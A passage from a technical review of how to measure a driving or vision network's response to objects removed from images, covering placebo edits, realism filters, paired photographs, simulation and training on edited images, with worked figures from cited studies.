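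Using the same seed for both images reduces the noise but can hide the noise that remains. Rerunning the unedited image with the same seed gives exactly the same path, so the noise floor appears to be zero. Yet a trivial change in the pixels may make a planner wait behind a van instead of passing it on the left, and may do so with only some seeds. The researcher therefore also needs to run a placebo edit with several seeds. Manalu and colleagues used three seeds and compared paths from the same scene and seed.

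Averaging the signed shifts over seeds and then measuring the length of the result reduces the noise, whereas averaging the lengths leaves the noise floor in place. Another method takes two independent measurements, d₁ and d₂, of the same edit, each equal to the true shift s plus noise. Because the two noise terms are unrelated, the dot product d₁·d₂ averages to |s|² and has no noise floor.

### Why subtracting a control is only approximate

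Subtracting the control's displacement directly from the edit's underestimates the true shift. In the first column of measured values above, subtracting the floor of 1.00 m gives 0.41 m for a true shift of 1.0 m and 0.04 m for a true shift of 0.3 m. Subtracting the squares of the displacements and then taking the square root gives the correct values.

When Manalu and colleagues edit a model's written reasoning, they subtract plain distances, using as a control a paraphrase that changes the words but not the meaning. Rewriting the stated decision of a model called ORION moved its path 0.018 m less on average than paraphrasing did. They conclude that the rewrite had no more effect than the paraphrase, which describes the result fairly. But if paraphrasing alone moves the path a good deal, subtracting distances would also make a small real effect look like no effect.

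Subtracting the square of the control shift from the square of the measured shift removes random noise, but not a systematic artifact. Suppose the object's absence shifts the path by 1.0 m and artifacts shift it back by 0.3 m, so the measured shift is 0.7 m. Subtracting the 0.3 m control shift directly gives 0.4 m, and subtracting the squares and taking the square root gives 0.63 m. Both are further from the true 1.0 m than the uncorrected 0.7 m.

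Signed changes avoid this problem. Let *o* be the object effect, *a* the effect of the artifacts at the object's location, and *a′* the effect of the control edit. Then

(o + a) − a′ = o + (a − a′).

The correction is exact if *a* and *a′* are equal, and in a street scene they often won't be.

Empty road is easier to fill than the space behind a truck, where the tool has to invent lane markings, a kerb and perhaps other vehicles instead of just continuing a texture. *ObjectDrop* (Winter, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) notes that if the mask leaves the removed object's shadow in view, the most likely fill is another object that would cast a similar shadow. A placebo region on empty road has no such shadow, so it won't cause this error.

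The control region may also matter less to driving. A smear in the lane ahead looks like debris, so it may affect the planned path even if the same smear on the pavement would not. Removing an irrelevant object, such as a car parked behind a barrier, gives the editing tool a harder area to fill. But the researcher then has to assume that the network ignores that car, which is the kind of assumption the test was meant to check.

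The object can mask an artifact's effect. Suppose a network plans a speed of 2 m/s behind a slow lead car. Adding a control smear in the next lane does not change the plan, because the lead car already limits the speed. Editing out the lead car leaves a smear in its place, and the network then plans 9 m/s, whereas it would plan 12 m/s on a real photograph of the empty lane. The control gives an estimate of zero for the editing effect, but the actual effect is −3 m/s.

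A researcher can partly avoid this by putting the placebo patch on a road that really was empty, as *Beyond the Leaderboard* did. The patch then lies in the lane with nothing else limiting the speed, although the fill is still easy. Using both kinds of control gives a better idea of the likely range than either alone.

### Photographing the scene twice

Some researchers have photographed x* itself. For *ObjectDrop*, professional photographers mounted a camera on a tripod, took a picture, removed one object by hand and took another, collecting 2,500 pairs. Winter and colleagues used the pairs to train an editing tool, but such pairs also let a researcher calculate both parts of a measured change. The researcher can run a network on the photograph with the object, an edited version of it and the real photograph without the object. The editing effect is the difference between the outputs for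 the edited version and the real photograph without the object, so no control is needed.

Photographing pairs is expensive, and Winter and colleagues note that the objects can't be very big, very heavy or very far away. This excludes many of the objects that matter most on a road. In *RORD*, Sagong, Yeo and colleagues (2022) built a much larger collection of 516,705 images from 3,447 scenes, including 334,275 outdoor images. The images come from videos with a fixed viewpoint, so the object can leave the picture by itself. Zhao and colleagues point out that this limits the collection to moving objects and makes it hard to keep the background the same. The restriction to moving objects is not too serious for pedestrians and traffic, but it excludes signs and parked cars. Background changes are harder to avoid in a busy street.

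*ORIDa* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 30,000 photographs of 200 objects. Most belong to sets of five: one of the empty background and four of the object in different positions. Such a set can also show whether an object's position matters, without any pasted pixels.

Pairs of real photographs need a baseline too, because clouds move and tripods shift slightly. Zhao and colleagues shrank and cropped their photographs to reduce misalignment. Comparing the network's outputs on two photographs of the empty scene would measure the effect of the remaining differences.

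A planner also needs more than one picture. A camera on a tripod shows what a stationary car would see, so the motion history given to the planner must also be that of a stationary car. A pair of tripod images can test whether a pedestrian stops the planner from setting off, but not whether it brakes from 10 m/s. To test braking, the researcher has to drive past the same place twice, and the two drives will never match exactly.

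A result can pass every control on edited images and still not hold on pairs of real ones. Gurram and colleagues' MedScope-4B scored 0.95 out of 1 on edited colonoscopy images. They then tested it on 103 pairs of unedited frames, each pair from a single video, with a polyp visible in only one of the two frames. MedScope-4B scored 0.243, the same as the model it was built from, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.466. The camera had moved between frames and the videos came from a new dataset, so editing is not the only difference between the two tests. Still, the controls had shown that MedScope-4B responded to the removal of lesions in edited images, and this did not make it better than its base model at telling real frames apart.

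### Rendering the scene twice

A simulator can produce a scene with and without the object while keeping everything else identical, including the other cars, the light and the motion history. The object can be any size or weight, and the researcher can repeat the test at any speed.

Objects can be removed from the input to ChauffeurNet, an early learned planner from Waymo, without leaving editing artifacts, because that input is a drawing of the road from above rather than a camera image. The drawing shows the lanes, traffic signals, other road users and the car's own past positions. To remove a stop sign, ChauffeurNet's developers left it out of the drawing. The edited drawing has no filled region, border or shadow, and is exactly what the planner would receive if the sign had never been there.

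ChauffeurNet behaved correctly in 20 scenarios run with and without stop signs, and in another 20 run with and without other vehicles. The paper presents this as confirmation that the network responds to the right causes. Training also sometimes hid the car's past motion to discourage the planner from simply continuing it. But 20 scenarios is a small sample. If they are independent, a planner that fails 14% of the time would still pass all 20 about 5% of the time. A test of correct behaviour can also miss smaller influences, such as a parked car that lowers the speed slightly without causing a mistake.

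The test leaves out perception, so the comparison does not include perception errors. On the road, a separate system finds and draws the stop signs and vehicles, and it can miss a sign or put a car in the wrong place.

For a network that takes camera images, the simulator has to render every pixel. The pictures with and without the object are then equally artificial, so within the simulated world the difference between them contains no editing effect. But comparing them doesn't show whether the network responds to rendered pedestrians as it does to photographed ones. A simulator can produce almost any scene, a much wider choice than paired photographs offer, but its images don't come from a real camera. A researcher with a few real pairs could recreate those scenes in the simulator and check whether removing the object changes the network's plan by the same amount in the renderings as in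 the photographs.

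## Can realism filters and better editing tools solve the problem?

Besides running control edits, researchers can try to reduce the artifacts by discarding edited images that look wrong or by using a better editing tool. Both help, but neither guarantees a small editing effect. A filter has to assess an edited image without the real photograph x*, so it relies on a substitute such as human opinion or similarity to other photographs.

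### What the filters compute

The most direct filter is to ask people. In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) changed the season, weather or surroundings of a simulated road while a network was driving on it. They asked people to rate the realism of single images from 1 to 5, and to judge whether the road had the same shape and direction in pairs of original and edited images. An image can score well on one question and badly on the other, because a tool may produce a realistic road that bends the wrong way.

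Human ratings are slow to collect, so most large studies filter automatically. One common method uses CLIP, a network that turns images and captions into lists of numbers that are similar when the caption fits the image. If an edit removes a pedestrian, the edited image should fit "an empty street" better than "a street with a pedestrian".

Baresi and colleagues used a segmentation network to check automatically whether an edit had changed the road. They scored the similarity of the road regions it found before and after the edit from 0 to 1, and discarded images that scored below 0.9. When an edit removes an object, the labels should change where the object was and nowhere else.

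Another filter measures how far an edited image lies from real ones in a network's feature space. The researcher runs many real photographs through the network, records its internal features, and computes their mean μ and covariance Σ. For an edited image with features x, the Mahalanobis distance is

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

With a single feature, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, used a relative version for edits that add bad weather or darkness. They took the distance to real photographs of the intended condition, such as rain, and subtracted the distance to real photographs of all the conditions together. This largely cancels the effect of features that all street scenes share.

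Ruck and colleagues also used three multimodal models as judges. Each model received the original and edited images and accepted the edit only if the new condition looked real and the rest of the scene was unchanged.

### A filter with two stages

Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, describe a filter that discards first whole images and then individual pixels. They built it for Gen4Seg, a pipeline that tests segmentation networks by changing an object's colour, material, size or position, or the weather or style of the whole image.

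The first stage uses CLIP. Let I and I* be the original and edited images, P and P* their captions, and E the list of numbers CLIP gives for each. The main score is the cosine of the angle between the change in the image and the change in the caption:

ρ = cos(E(I*) − E(I), E(P*) − E(P)).

Suppose CLIP represented each image or caption with only two numbers, and deleting "pedestrian" from the caption shifted its numbers by (0, 1). If the edit shifts the image's numbers by (0, 0.5), ρ is 1. If the edit also turns the sky grey, making the shift (0.5, 0.5), ρ falls to 0.71. Because ρ doesn't depend on the size of the change, Yin and colleagues also check that the edited image resembles the original and fits its new caption. A small smear on the road would probably have little effect on any of these scores, because CLIP summarises the whole image.

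The second stage looks for local faults using a surrogate, which is a segmentation network trained on real images. Yin and colleagues used one called UperNet. The edited images inherit the correct pixel labels of the originals, adjusted if an object has moved. For each pixel, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the surrogate gives to the correct label. Let l_g be the average loss over all pixels of class g, such as "bus", in the real images. The filter discards a pixel of that class in an edited image if its loss Y satisfies

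Y > 2·l_g or Y < l_g/2.

If l_g is 0.2, a pixel with p = 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 and fails, while one with p = 0.75 has a loss of 0.29 and passes. But a pixel with p = 0.99 has a loss of 0.01 and also fails. This is odd because a good segmentation network is confident and correct about most pixels, so the lower limit, applied literally, would discard most of an ordinary photograph. That evidently didn't happen, since the discarded regions covered more than a tenth of the image in only 14 of 200 edited images. The upper limit presumably caused most of the discards.

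The evidence that this stage works is thin. In the examples shown, the discarded regions lie along object boundaries or contain failed or meaningless content. Yin and colleagues compared four surrogates on 200 images. The strongest, Mask2Former, rejected 23 images, while UperNet rejected 14. The remaining images had a CLIP score of 0.903 with Mask2Former and 0.879 with UperNet. Yin and colleagues conclude that the choice of surrogate matters little, but the first stage already selects images with CLIP. The comparison also has no unfiltered baseline and doesn't show whether the tested networks' scores changed. In addition, the final dataset was cleaned by hand.

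The pixel stage would be hard to use with a planner. Discarding a pixel removes it from the score but not from the image, so the tested network still receives the artifact. The researcher can still score a segmentation network on the remaining pixels because it labels each one, but a planner produces one path from the whole image, so the researcher has to keep or discard the entire image.

### How often the filters are wrong

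Baresi and colleagues checked their road filter against human answers for 108 image pairs. At least two-thirds of the participants agreed on 87 of the pairs.

| | People: same road | People: different road |
|---|---|---|
| Filter accepts | 48 | 3 |
| Filter rejects | 16 | 20 |

The reported error rates of 3% and 18% are shares of all 87 pairs. The filter accepted 3 of the 23 edits that had changed the road (13%) and rejected 16 of the 64 that had not (25%). The table omits the 21 pairs without agreement, which were probably among the hardest.

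Even the 13% depends on how the researchers chose the pairs. They took equal numbers of accepted and rejected images, whereas in use the filter discarded 48% of the images from one tool, 12% from another and less than 1% from a third. If the table's error rates for accepted and rejected images also held for the tool with the 12% rejection rate, then out of 1,000 images the filter would accept 880, about 52 of them with a changed road, and reject 120, about 67 with a changed road. It would miss 44% of the bad edits. This estimate rests on only three errors, so the true figure could be quite different, but a low error rate in a balanced sample doesn't guarantee a low one in use.

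The judges in Ruck and colleagues' study disagreed more. Six tools added fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 clear daytime photographs.

| Judge | Edited images accepted (%) | Real photographs accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.9 | 96.9 |
| GPT-4o | 72.2 | 91.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.8 | 99.4 |

Claude and GPT-4o agreed fairly well on the edited images (0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but each agreed less with Gemini (0.37 and 0.45). All three ranked the four generative tools in the same order, so Ruck and colleagues recommend using the scores to compare tools, not as absolute measures of realism. But a filter has to accept or reject each image, and the judges differ on those decisions. Gemini separated real from edited images best, so averaging its answers with the others' may make the filter worse.

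The judges accepted 93.3% of the best tool's rain edits, the same rate as for real photographs of rain. However, they compared each edit with its original, while they saw each real photograph alone and assessed only the weather. Ruck and colleagues didn't check the judges against people, and newer models may agree more closely.

Another way to validate edited images is to compare a perception network's outputs on real and generated ones. Zhu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *SceneCrafter*, did this for a Waymo tool that edits eight camera views together. They ran a segmentation network on 8,000 images and computed the share of pixels in each of 26 classes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and generated shares,

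Σ p ln(p/q),

was only 0.011, where 0 means identical shares. But this measure ignores where things are. If the network missed a car in one generated image and found a nonexistent car of the same size in another, the shares would not change. Zhu and colleagues also report that a 3D detector rarely missed objects in the generated images, without giving a rate. Both checks used whole generated scenes, so they say little about the patch of road left by a removed pedestrian.

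### Do generative fills keep the image in-distribution?

Researchers often prefer generative fills because these should keep an edited image in-distribution, meaning similar to the training data. In an early test, Agarwal and Nguyen added an inpainting tool called DeepFill to three attribution methods. Sliding-Patch moves a grey square across the image and records how the classifier's output changes, LIME greys out random regions, and MP2 blurs a growing region until the classifier no longer recognises the object. The new versions filled the same regions with plausible content instead.

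They scored the resulting maps in two ways, and lower is better for both. Localisation error is the share of images where a box drawn from the map misses the labelled object. The deletion score is the classifier's average confidence as the top-ranked pixels are removed.

| Method | Localisation error, original (%) | Localisation error, inpainted (%) | Deletion score, original | Deletion score, inpainted |
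|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding-Patch | 41.9 | 39.0 | 0.200 | 0.177 |
| LIME | 28.1 | 26.6 | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| MP2 | 24.4 | 24.0 | 0.153 | 0.131 |

The improvements are consistent but modest, and neither score is ideal. The localisation score is higher for maps that highlight the object, even when the classifier uses the background. The deletion score replaces pixels with a flat colour, which creates the same kind of unnatural image that inpainting was meant to avoid.

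The results for patches placed outside the object's box are more relevant. A grey patch there changed the classifier's probability by 0.09 on average, and an inpainted one changed it by 0.04. Some of this change reflects real use of the background, but inpainting seems to have removed much of the editing effect. Inpainting also made the maps more stable when the researchers changed settings such as the patch size or LIME's random seed, though LIME's original version was more stable on many pictures of birds and medium-sized objects.

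Later tests of flat colours by Jain and colleagues also support replacing grey fills. But Gurram and colleagues' results varied with the inpainting tool, which gives less reason to trust results from any single tool.

Yin and colleagues tested the in-distribution claim more directly with GradNorm, which uses a network's gradients to score how unusual an image is. They compared the scores of original images with those of images in which an object had been moved or shrunk. The two histograms overlapped by 92–93%, compared with about 83% for an older tool. This is an improvement, but different kinds of image can have the same score. Nebioglu and colleagues could distinguish original from inpainted backgrounds by their frequency spectrum, so an edit may be in-distribution by one measure and not by another.

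Yin and colleagues also passed images through the diffusion process without editing them. The average score of 13 segmentation networks fell from 84.4 to 83.2 out of 100. Yin and colleagues call this negligible compared with the effect of the edits. That is fair for changes of material, which lowered the score to 60.0. But changes of colour lowered it only to 80.5, so the diffusion process alone could account for almost a third of that drop.

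### When the tool puts the car back

Even a perfect inpainting tool would not reliably remove objects. It would draw the fill y from p(y | c), the distribution of what appears in that region in real photographs when the rest of the image is c. The edited image would be in-distribution, but if 30% of real photographs with those surroundings have a car in that region, 30% of the fills would too.

Let q be the probability that the tool paints in a similar object, and suppose the network responds to the replacement as it did to the original. The average measured change is then

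(1 − q) × object effect,

if there are no other artifacts. With an object effect of +4.0 m/s and q = 0.3, the researcher would measure +2.8 m/s on average. The bias is largest where the object is most expected, such as a car in a row of parked cars or a pedestrian on a busy crossing. Averaging over more random seeds doesn't remove it. The average only becomes a more precise answer to a different question, namely how the plan would change if the network saw a typical object or background there.

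Ekin, Yildirim and colleagues (2024) tested this on COCO photographs in *CLIPAway*. They erased labelled objects and used CLIP to classify the region before and after, counting a removal as successful if the original class was no longer CLIP's top prediction. They also computed the Fréchet inception distance, where lower values indicate more realistic images.

| Tool | Fréchet inception distance | Successful removals (%) |
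|---|---|---|
| LaMa | 65.8 | 78.3 |
| MAT | 63.4 | 80.6 |
| Blended Latent Diffusion | 72.2 | 85.7 |
| Stable Diffusion inpainting | 59.2 | 70.5 |
| Stable Diffusion inpainting with CLIPAway | 57.3 | 84.8 |

Stable Diffusion without CLIPAway had the best realism score and the lowest removal rate. One reason may be that the score measures the distance between the edited images and the originals, which still contain the objects, so painting an object back in need not hurt it. Not every failure is a replacement, since a region may also contain a second object or surroundings that suggest one. But all the tools edited the same photographs, so such regions can't easily explain the differences between the tools.

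Prompting the tool with the word "background" made no difference. CLIPAway instead computes one list of numbers b that emphasises the background and another, o, that emphasises the object. It guides the fill with

b − (b·o/|o|²) o,

which removes the part of b that points in the direction of o.

Driving data make the problem worse because nearly every recorded street has traffic. Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary inpainting methods removed vehicles poorly for this reason. They therefore trained a model only on the background, by adding noise to the pixels outside the road users and scoring the model only on how well it restored those pixels, so it was not trained to draw vehicles. They used this model to remove road users from images of real streets, then trained the final editor on the resulting image pairs. However, a car's shadow can fall outside the masked area, so the model may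 still have learned to draw shadows. The final editor also redraws all eight views in full, which can leave traces far from the removed object.

Tools trained to remove objects, including ObjectClear, are still built on an assumption about what belongs in the gap, just a different one. If another car was queued behind the removed one, x* contains that car, and a tool that always paints empty road will make the removed car look too important. The researcher needs to decide what should appear behind the object, using earlier frames or other cameras if possible, and check that the fill shows it. A realism filter won't catch a wrong fill, because a replacement car can look perfectly real even when the road should be empty.

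### Four objections to filtering

An image that looks real to people may still be unlike the images a network was trained on. In Baresi and colleagues' simulations, edits made from written instructions looked the least realistic to people, but they had to pass the same road filter as the others. These instruction edits accounted for 411 of the 600 driving failures, and the two inpainting methods for 97 and 92. The instruction edits were also further from the networks' training images, so unfamiliar scenery may have caused some of the failures. Either way, preserving the road's shape was not enough to make the images equivalent for the network.

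Ruck and colleagues found a similar disagreement for night edits. The judges accepted 95.8% of the night edits from the two best tools, but every tool's night edits were at least 65 times as far from real night photographs in feature space as real night photographs were from one another. They suspect that the features depend too much on colour and brightness. That may be right, but a driving network's features might depend on them too, and the study didn't test a driving network.

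Filters and control edits detect different faults. A filter can find an incompletely removed car, which a placebo edit on empty road can't. The placebo edit can show that the network responds to editing traces that neither people nor a filter detect. Researchers can combine the two by checking whether placebo edits with better realism scores change the plan less. If they don't, the filter isn't measuring anything that affects that network's plan.

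Filters may also discard rare but valid scenes. Ruck and colleagues' judges rejected 6.7% of real rain photographs and 8.3% of real snow photographs, perhaps because some showed only light rain or patchy snow. A filter based on distance from the training data would probably reject real photographs of rare hazards too. Researchers can reduce this by setting the threshold with real photographs of rare scenes. For removals, they can also compare the edited image with the original. If the original has a distance of 30 and the edited version 31, the scene was already unusual and the edit made it only slightly more so.

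A third objection is that a filter built on the tested network is circular. If a researcher keeps only the edits that hardly change a planner's internal features, those edits will probably hardly change its path either, so the planner will look insensitive to objects. Gen4Seg's pixel filter has a milder version of this problem. It discards pixels where the surrogate network's loss is unusually high, and the tested networks may do badly on many of the same pixels, so they can look more robust than they are. Yin and colleagues set the limit at twice the average loss to avoid discarding too much, and the surrogate, UperNet, was not one of the 13 networks they tested.

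An independent network reduces the circularity, but the first objection returns because a different network can't show what is unfamiliar to the tested one. As a compromise, the researcher can use the tested network's features only on placebo edits, to choose the editing tool and its settings. The researcher then fixes the tool and settings before looking at any of the network's plans for the object edits, and reports the results both with and without filtering.

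Dropping failed edits also changes which scenes the study covers. Suppose 60 of 100 scenes contain a lone pedestrian, whose removal raises the planned speed by 4 m/s, and 40 contain a pedestrian in a crowd, whose removal raises it by 1 m/s. The average increase across all 100 scenes is 2.8 m/s. Crowds are harder to edit, so a filter that classifies every image correctly might keep 54 scenes from the first group and only 12 from the second. The average over the remaining scenes would then be 3.5 m/s, which overstates the effect of pedestrians on planned speed.

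Baresi and colleagues generated a new image whenever the filter rejected one, which keeps the scene in the study but takes longer. For scenes that fail repeatedly, the researcher can report how many of each type are missing and give the remaining scenes of that type more weight. In the example, weighting each lone-pedestrian scene by 60/54 and each crowd scene by 40/12 restores the average of 2.8 m/s. Weighting assumes that the missing scenes resemble the remaining ones of the same type, and it can't help if a whole type is missing. Yin and colleagues, for instance, excluded people and animals facing the camera because their tool distorted faces. In a driving test, the same rule would remove every pedestrian who is looking at the car.

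## Does training the network on edited images help?

Instead of changing the edits, researchers can also add edited images with correct labels to the network's training data. This should make artifacts familiar, so that edited images are no longer out-of-distribution. Artifacts should also no longer help predict the label, so the network shouldn't learn to respond to them. The approach can work. When Jain and colleagues retrained a ResNet on images with missing squares, its predictions became much more stable under masking.

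Whether artifacts predict anything depends on how the researcher builds the training set. Let Y be the label and t whether an image has been edited. As a minimum, the training set needs

P(Y | t) = P(Y),

which means that edited and unedited images have the same mix of labels. Correct labels don't guarantee this. A network that understood every scene perfectly would gain nothing from an editing trace, but real networks are often unsure, and then any cue that goes with the label reduces the training error.

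*Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017) shows one way to make an editing trace uninformative. It trained object detectors on images with pasted-in objects, but the cut-out edges made the detectors worse. It then produced several copies of each scene that differed only in how the edges were blended. Training on these copies raised average precision, a standard detection score out of 100, by 8 points compared with no blending.

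### A driving model trained with objects removed

The model in *Who Make Drivers Stop?* was trained on scenes with objects removed. It predicts whether a human driver will "go", which means carrying on unaffected, or "stop", which means stopping, yielding or swerving for something. The training clips come from 104 hours of driving recorded by the Honda Research Institute. The model receives three frames covering about a second, and a separate system detects and tracks the vehicles and pedestrians in them.

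To remove object k, the researchers give the model a mask for each frame t:

M_t(i, j) = 0 if pixel (i, j) lies in the object's bounding box, and 1 otherwise.

They also delete the object from the list of tracked objects. The model doesn't need a fill for the masked pixels because it uses partial convolutions, a type of layer invented for inpainting. An ordinary convolution multiplies each small window of pixels X by weights W and adds up the results. A partial convolution leaves out the masked pixels and scales up the rest:

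output = W · (X ⊙ M) × (pixels in the window / unmasked pixels in the window) + bias.

If three of the nine pixels in a window are masked, the sum over the other six is multiplied by 1.5. A window with no visible pixels gives zero. Any position whose window contained at least one visible pixel counts as known in the next layer, so the hole shrinks with each layer as information spreads inwards from its surroundings.

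During training, the researchers remove a randomly chosen object from "go" clips and keep the label. A driver who passed a pedestrian on the pavement without reacting would presumably have done the same if the pavement had been empty. "Stop" clips are harder because, although removing an irrelevant object would leave the label unchanged, someone would first have to identify which object is irrelevant, and the method is meant to avoid that labelling. Removing the known cause doesn't give a reliable label either, since a car waiting behind another at a red light would still wait if the car in front were gone.

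After training, the researchers take a "stop" clip, remove each object in turn and pick the one whose removal gives the highest score for "go". *DROID* (Li, Chan and Chen, 2021) extended the method with a larger model that processes about 6.7 seconds of video and also represents lane markings, crosswalks and traffic lights. The table shows how often each model picked the object that human annotators had marked as the cause, averaged over ten thresholds for how closely the model's box must overlap the annotators' box.

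| Reason for stopping | Test frames | 2020 model, without removals in training (%) | 2020 model, with (%) | DROID, without (%) | DROID, with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing vehicle | 311 | 34.4 | 43.0 | 29.0 | 32.5 |
| Crossing pedestrian | 84 | 18.9 | 27.0 | 13.2 | 12.9 |
| Parked vehicle | 136 | 24.7 | 39.8 | 27.3 | 28.4 |
| Congestion | 99 | 79.7 | 81.0 | 52.2 | 57.5 |

Training with removals helped in seven of the eight comparisons. Some of the gains are based on few frames. For example, at the loosest overlap threshold, the 2020 model's correct frames for pedestrians rose from 23 to 30. A simpler version of that model, without the list of tracked objects, did not benefit consistently. DROID's scores are lower overall partly because it is one model for all four situations, whereas the earlier study trained a separate model for each.

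DROID's accuracy on pedestrians did not improve. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the tracker found about 17 vehicles for every pedestrian, so random removal mostly taught the model about traffic without certain vehicles. They propose choosing the type of object first.

DROID also became better at its basic task of predicting "go" or "stop" on ordinary test clips. Its accuracy rose from 86.2% to 92.6%, and the average of its accuracies for "go" and "stop" rose from 79.3% to 87.6%. These gains don't show that the model tolerates masks, because nothing is masked in those clips.

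### Could a mask come to mean "go"?

Every masked clip in both models' training data is labelled "go", so a model could learn that a hole in the image means "go", whatever is missing. Neither paper discusses this risk, reports balancing the masked clips across the two labels, or tests what happens when an empty patch of road is masked in a "stop" clip. The models may have learned this cue, but that is only an inference from how the researchers built the training data.

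The researchers remove an object from "stop" clips and take a rise in the "go" score as evidence that it mattered. If the network learned to associate masks with "go", this would distort the results, because masking any object, even a parked car that the driver never noticed, would raise the score.

The good results on ordinary clips show only that the model doesn't rely on the mask alone. As written, the published pseudocode masks an object in every "go" clip that contains more than one, so nearly all the unmasked training clips are "stop" clips. A model that learned only from the mask would then answer "stop" to every ordinary test clip and be right about 23% of the time, far below DROID's 92.6%. But *DROID* describes the removals as new data points, which suggests that the masked clips may have been added to the originals. A model trained on both could treat every mask as a sign of "go"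 and still do perfectly well on unmasked clips.

Accuracy at picking the cause is also a weak check. The method ranks the objects in a scene, so a push towards "go" that is equal for all of them would leave the ranking unchanged. If the push grew with the size of the hole, it might even improve the scores, because the closest vehicle usually has the largest box and, according to Li and colleagues, annotators marked the closest object of the relevant type as the cause.

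In one scene in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, removing any one of a group of pedestrians gave a high score for "go", although the others were still in the way. This could happen if the model had learned that masks mean "go", but the researchers suspected that the mask's effect had spread to the neighbouring pedestrians through the partial convolutions. When they instead erased each pedestrian with an inpainting tool and ran the same model without masks, the scores were lower. This result fits both explanations, because the inpainted images had no masks.

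A simple test would mask empty road in "stop" clips, using boxes of the same sizes as the objects. If the "go" score rises, the model is responding to the mask. Researchers could also add these masked clips to the training data to balance it, since hiding empty road doesn't remove the reason for stopping. This would not balance deletions from the object list, because empty road has no entry there. For those, researchers could use clips of cars waiting at red lights, where the light remains a reason to stop whichever vehicle or pedestrian is removed. The Honda recordings label these stops separately.

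Another solution is to remove objects from a map instead of from the image. *Potential Field as Scene Affordance for Behavior Change-Based Visual Risk Object Identification* (2024) adapts the same go/stop method to an overhead map of the road, in which each object exerts a repulsive force. Removing an object means leaving out its force, so no pixels are masked. The predictor also learns from these maps, so, as with ChauffeurNet, the result provides little evidence of how a network responds to a camera image.

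### Evidence that networks learn such cues

A detector for unexpected road obstacles shows how training on edited images can help and how it can go wrong. Lis, Honari and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them*, repainted the road in overlapping windows and trained a network to compare the result with the original photograph. The two images differ where an obstacle was erased, but they also differ elsewhere because the inpainting tool doesn't reproduce road markings and texture exactly.

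The network learned to ignore most of these flaws. On photographs of unusual obstacles in daylight, its average precision was 84.7 out of 100, while a plain pixel-by-pixel comparison scored 15.3. The training set suited this purpose because the tool repaints the whole road whether or not there is an obstacle, so inpainting flaws appear with both labels.

Lis and colleagues made the obstacles by cutting people, vehicles and signs out of other street photographs and pasting them onto the road, which left sharp edges only around the obstacles. The network became oversensitive to fine detail and raised false alarms on rough road surfaces. To correct this, they blurred the images and added noise to the training roads. When set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels, the network wrongly flagged 14.8% of the clear road if trained without the noise and 2.3% if trained with it. The noise made little difference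 on smoother roads, and in falling snow both the noise and the blur made detection worse.

Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, studied the problem for image classifiers trained on both photographs and fully generated images. Suppose most landbirds in the photographs are on land and most waterbirds are on water. Adding generated landbirds on water evens out the totals, but a bird on water is now probably a landbird if the image is generated and a waterbird if it is a photograph. A network that can tell the two kinds of image apart can use this pattern to predict the label. Qraitem and colleagues prove that, for a dataset with this kind of imbalance, adding generated images can't make the label independent of the background and the image's origin together, because the added images don't change the imbalance among the photographs.

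They tested several training schemes on photographs of dogs and birds, and measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of animal and background.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy on photographs (%) |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 30.6 |
| Photographs mixed with a balanced generated set | 48.9 |
| Photographs mixed with enough generated images to equalise the groups | 59.5 |
| Photographs first, then generated images | 59.6 |
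| Generated images first, then photographs | 72.6 |

Even training on mixtures of photographs and generated images worked better than training on photographs alone. Training on the two sources in separate stages worked better still, but only in one order, so separation can't be the whole explanation. The evidence that the mixed networks used generation traces is indirect. Photographs and generated images formed separate clusters in the networks' internal features, and in one example a heat map highlighted a generated dog's foot that had three toes instead of four.

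Inpainting leaves a trace that networks can easily learn to rely on when the trace predicts the label. Nebioglu and colleagues trained a network to recognise inpainted images, and it scored 0.952. When they copied the original pixels back outside the filled region, the score fell to 0.567, close to chance. The network had relied mostly on faint changes the autoencoder makes across the whole image. A driving network trained on inpainted "go" scenes could learn to rely on the same trace, and copying back the original pixels before training would remove much of it.

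### Erasing objects from street scenes

Shetty and colleagues, who found that a segmentation network used cars to tell road from sidewalk, also tried to train it not to. They first measured how often removing one type of object noticeably changed the labelling of another. Removing a car changed the labelling of the road in 21% of images and of the sidewalk in 22%. Most other pairs of objects showed little or no effect, and they argue that inpainting artifacts would have disturbed the labels whichever object was removed. This is a good argument against a general reaction to inpainting, but a weaker one against artifacts specific to cars, such as a leftover shadow on the road.

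They then trained the network on images with objects erased, keeping the correct labels for everything else. Erasing objects at random lowered the network's overall score from 0.377 to 0.320, because the tool often had to erase large objects such as beds, sofas and mountains. Preferring small objects gave 0.379. The best score, 0.385, came from preferring objects that the network already recognised well and penalising the network for reporting the erased object in the filled region. That penalty may create a new cue, since it teaches the network that inpainted texture is not a car.

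| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Road affected by removing a car | 21% | 9% |
| Sidewalk affected by removing a car | 22% | 14% |
| Road overlap, photographs without cars | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Sidewalk overlap, photographs without cars | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Road overlap, photographs with cars | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Sidewalk overlap, photographs with cars | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The results in the first two rows may have improved because the network had become used to inpainting or because it relied less on cars. The results on unedited photographs without cars at least partly support the second explanation, because those photographs contain no inpainting.

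A similar experiment with image classifiers gave smaller gains. Shetty and colleagues counted how often a classifier scored an object higher with that object erased than with something else erased. This happened in 34% of cases with ordinary training, 32% after training on images with random objects erased, and 25% when the training also penalised such mistakes. For computer mice, the rate fell from 95% to 36%. On real photographs of objects in unusual places, average precision rose from 0.50 to 0.54 with random erasing and to 0.52 with the penalty.

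### Getting used to rendered scenes

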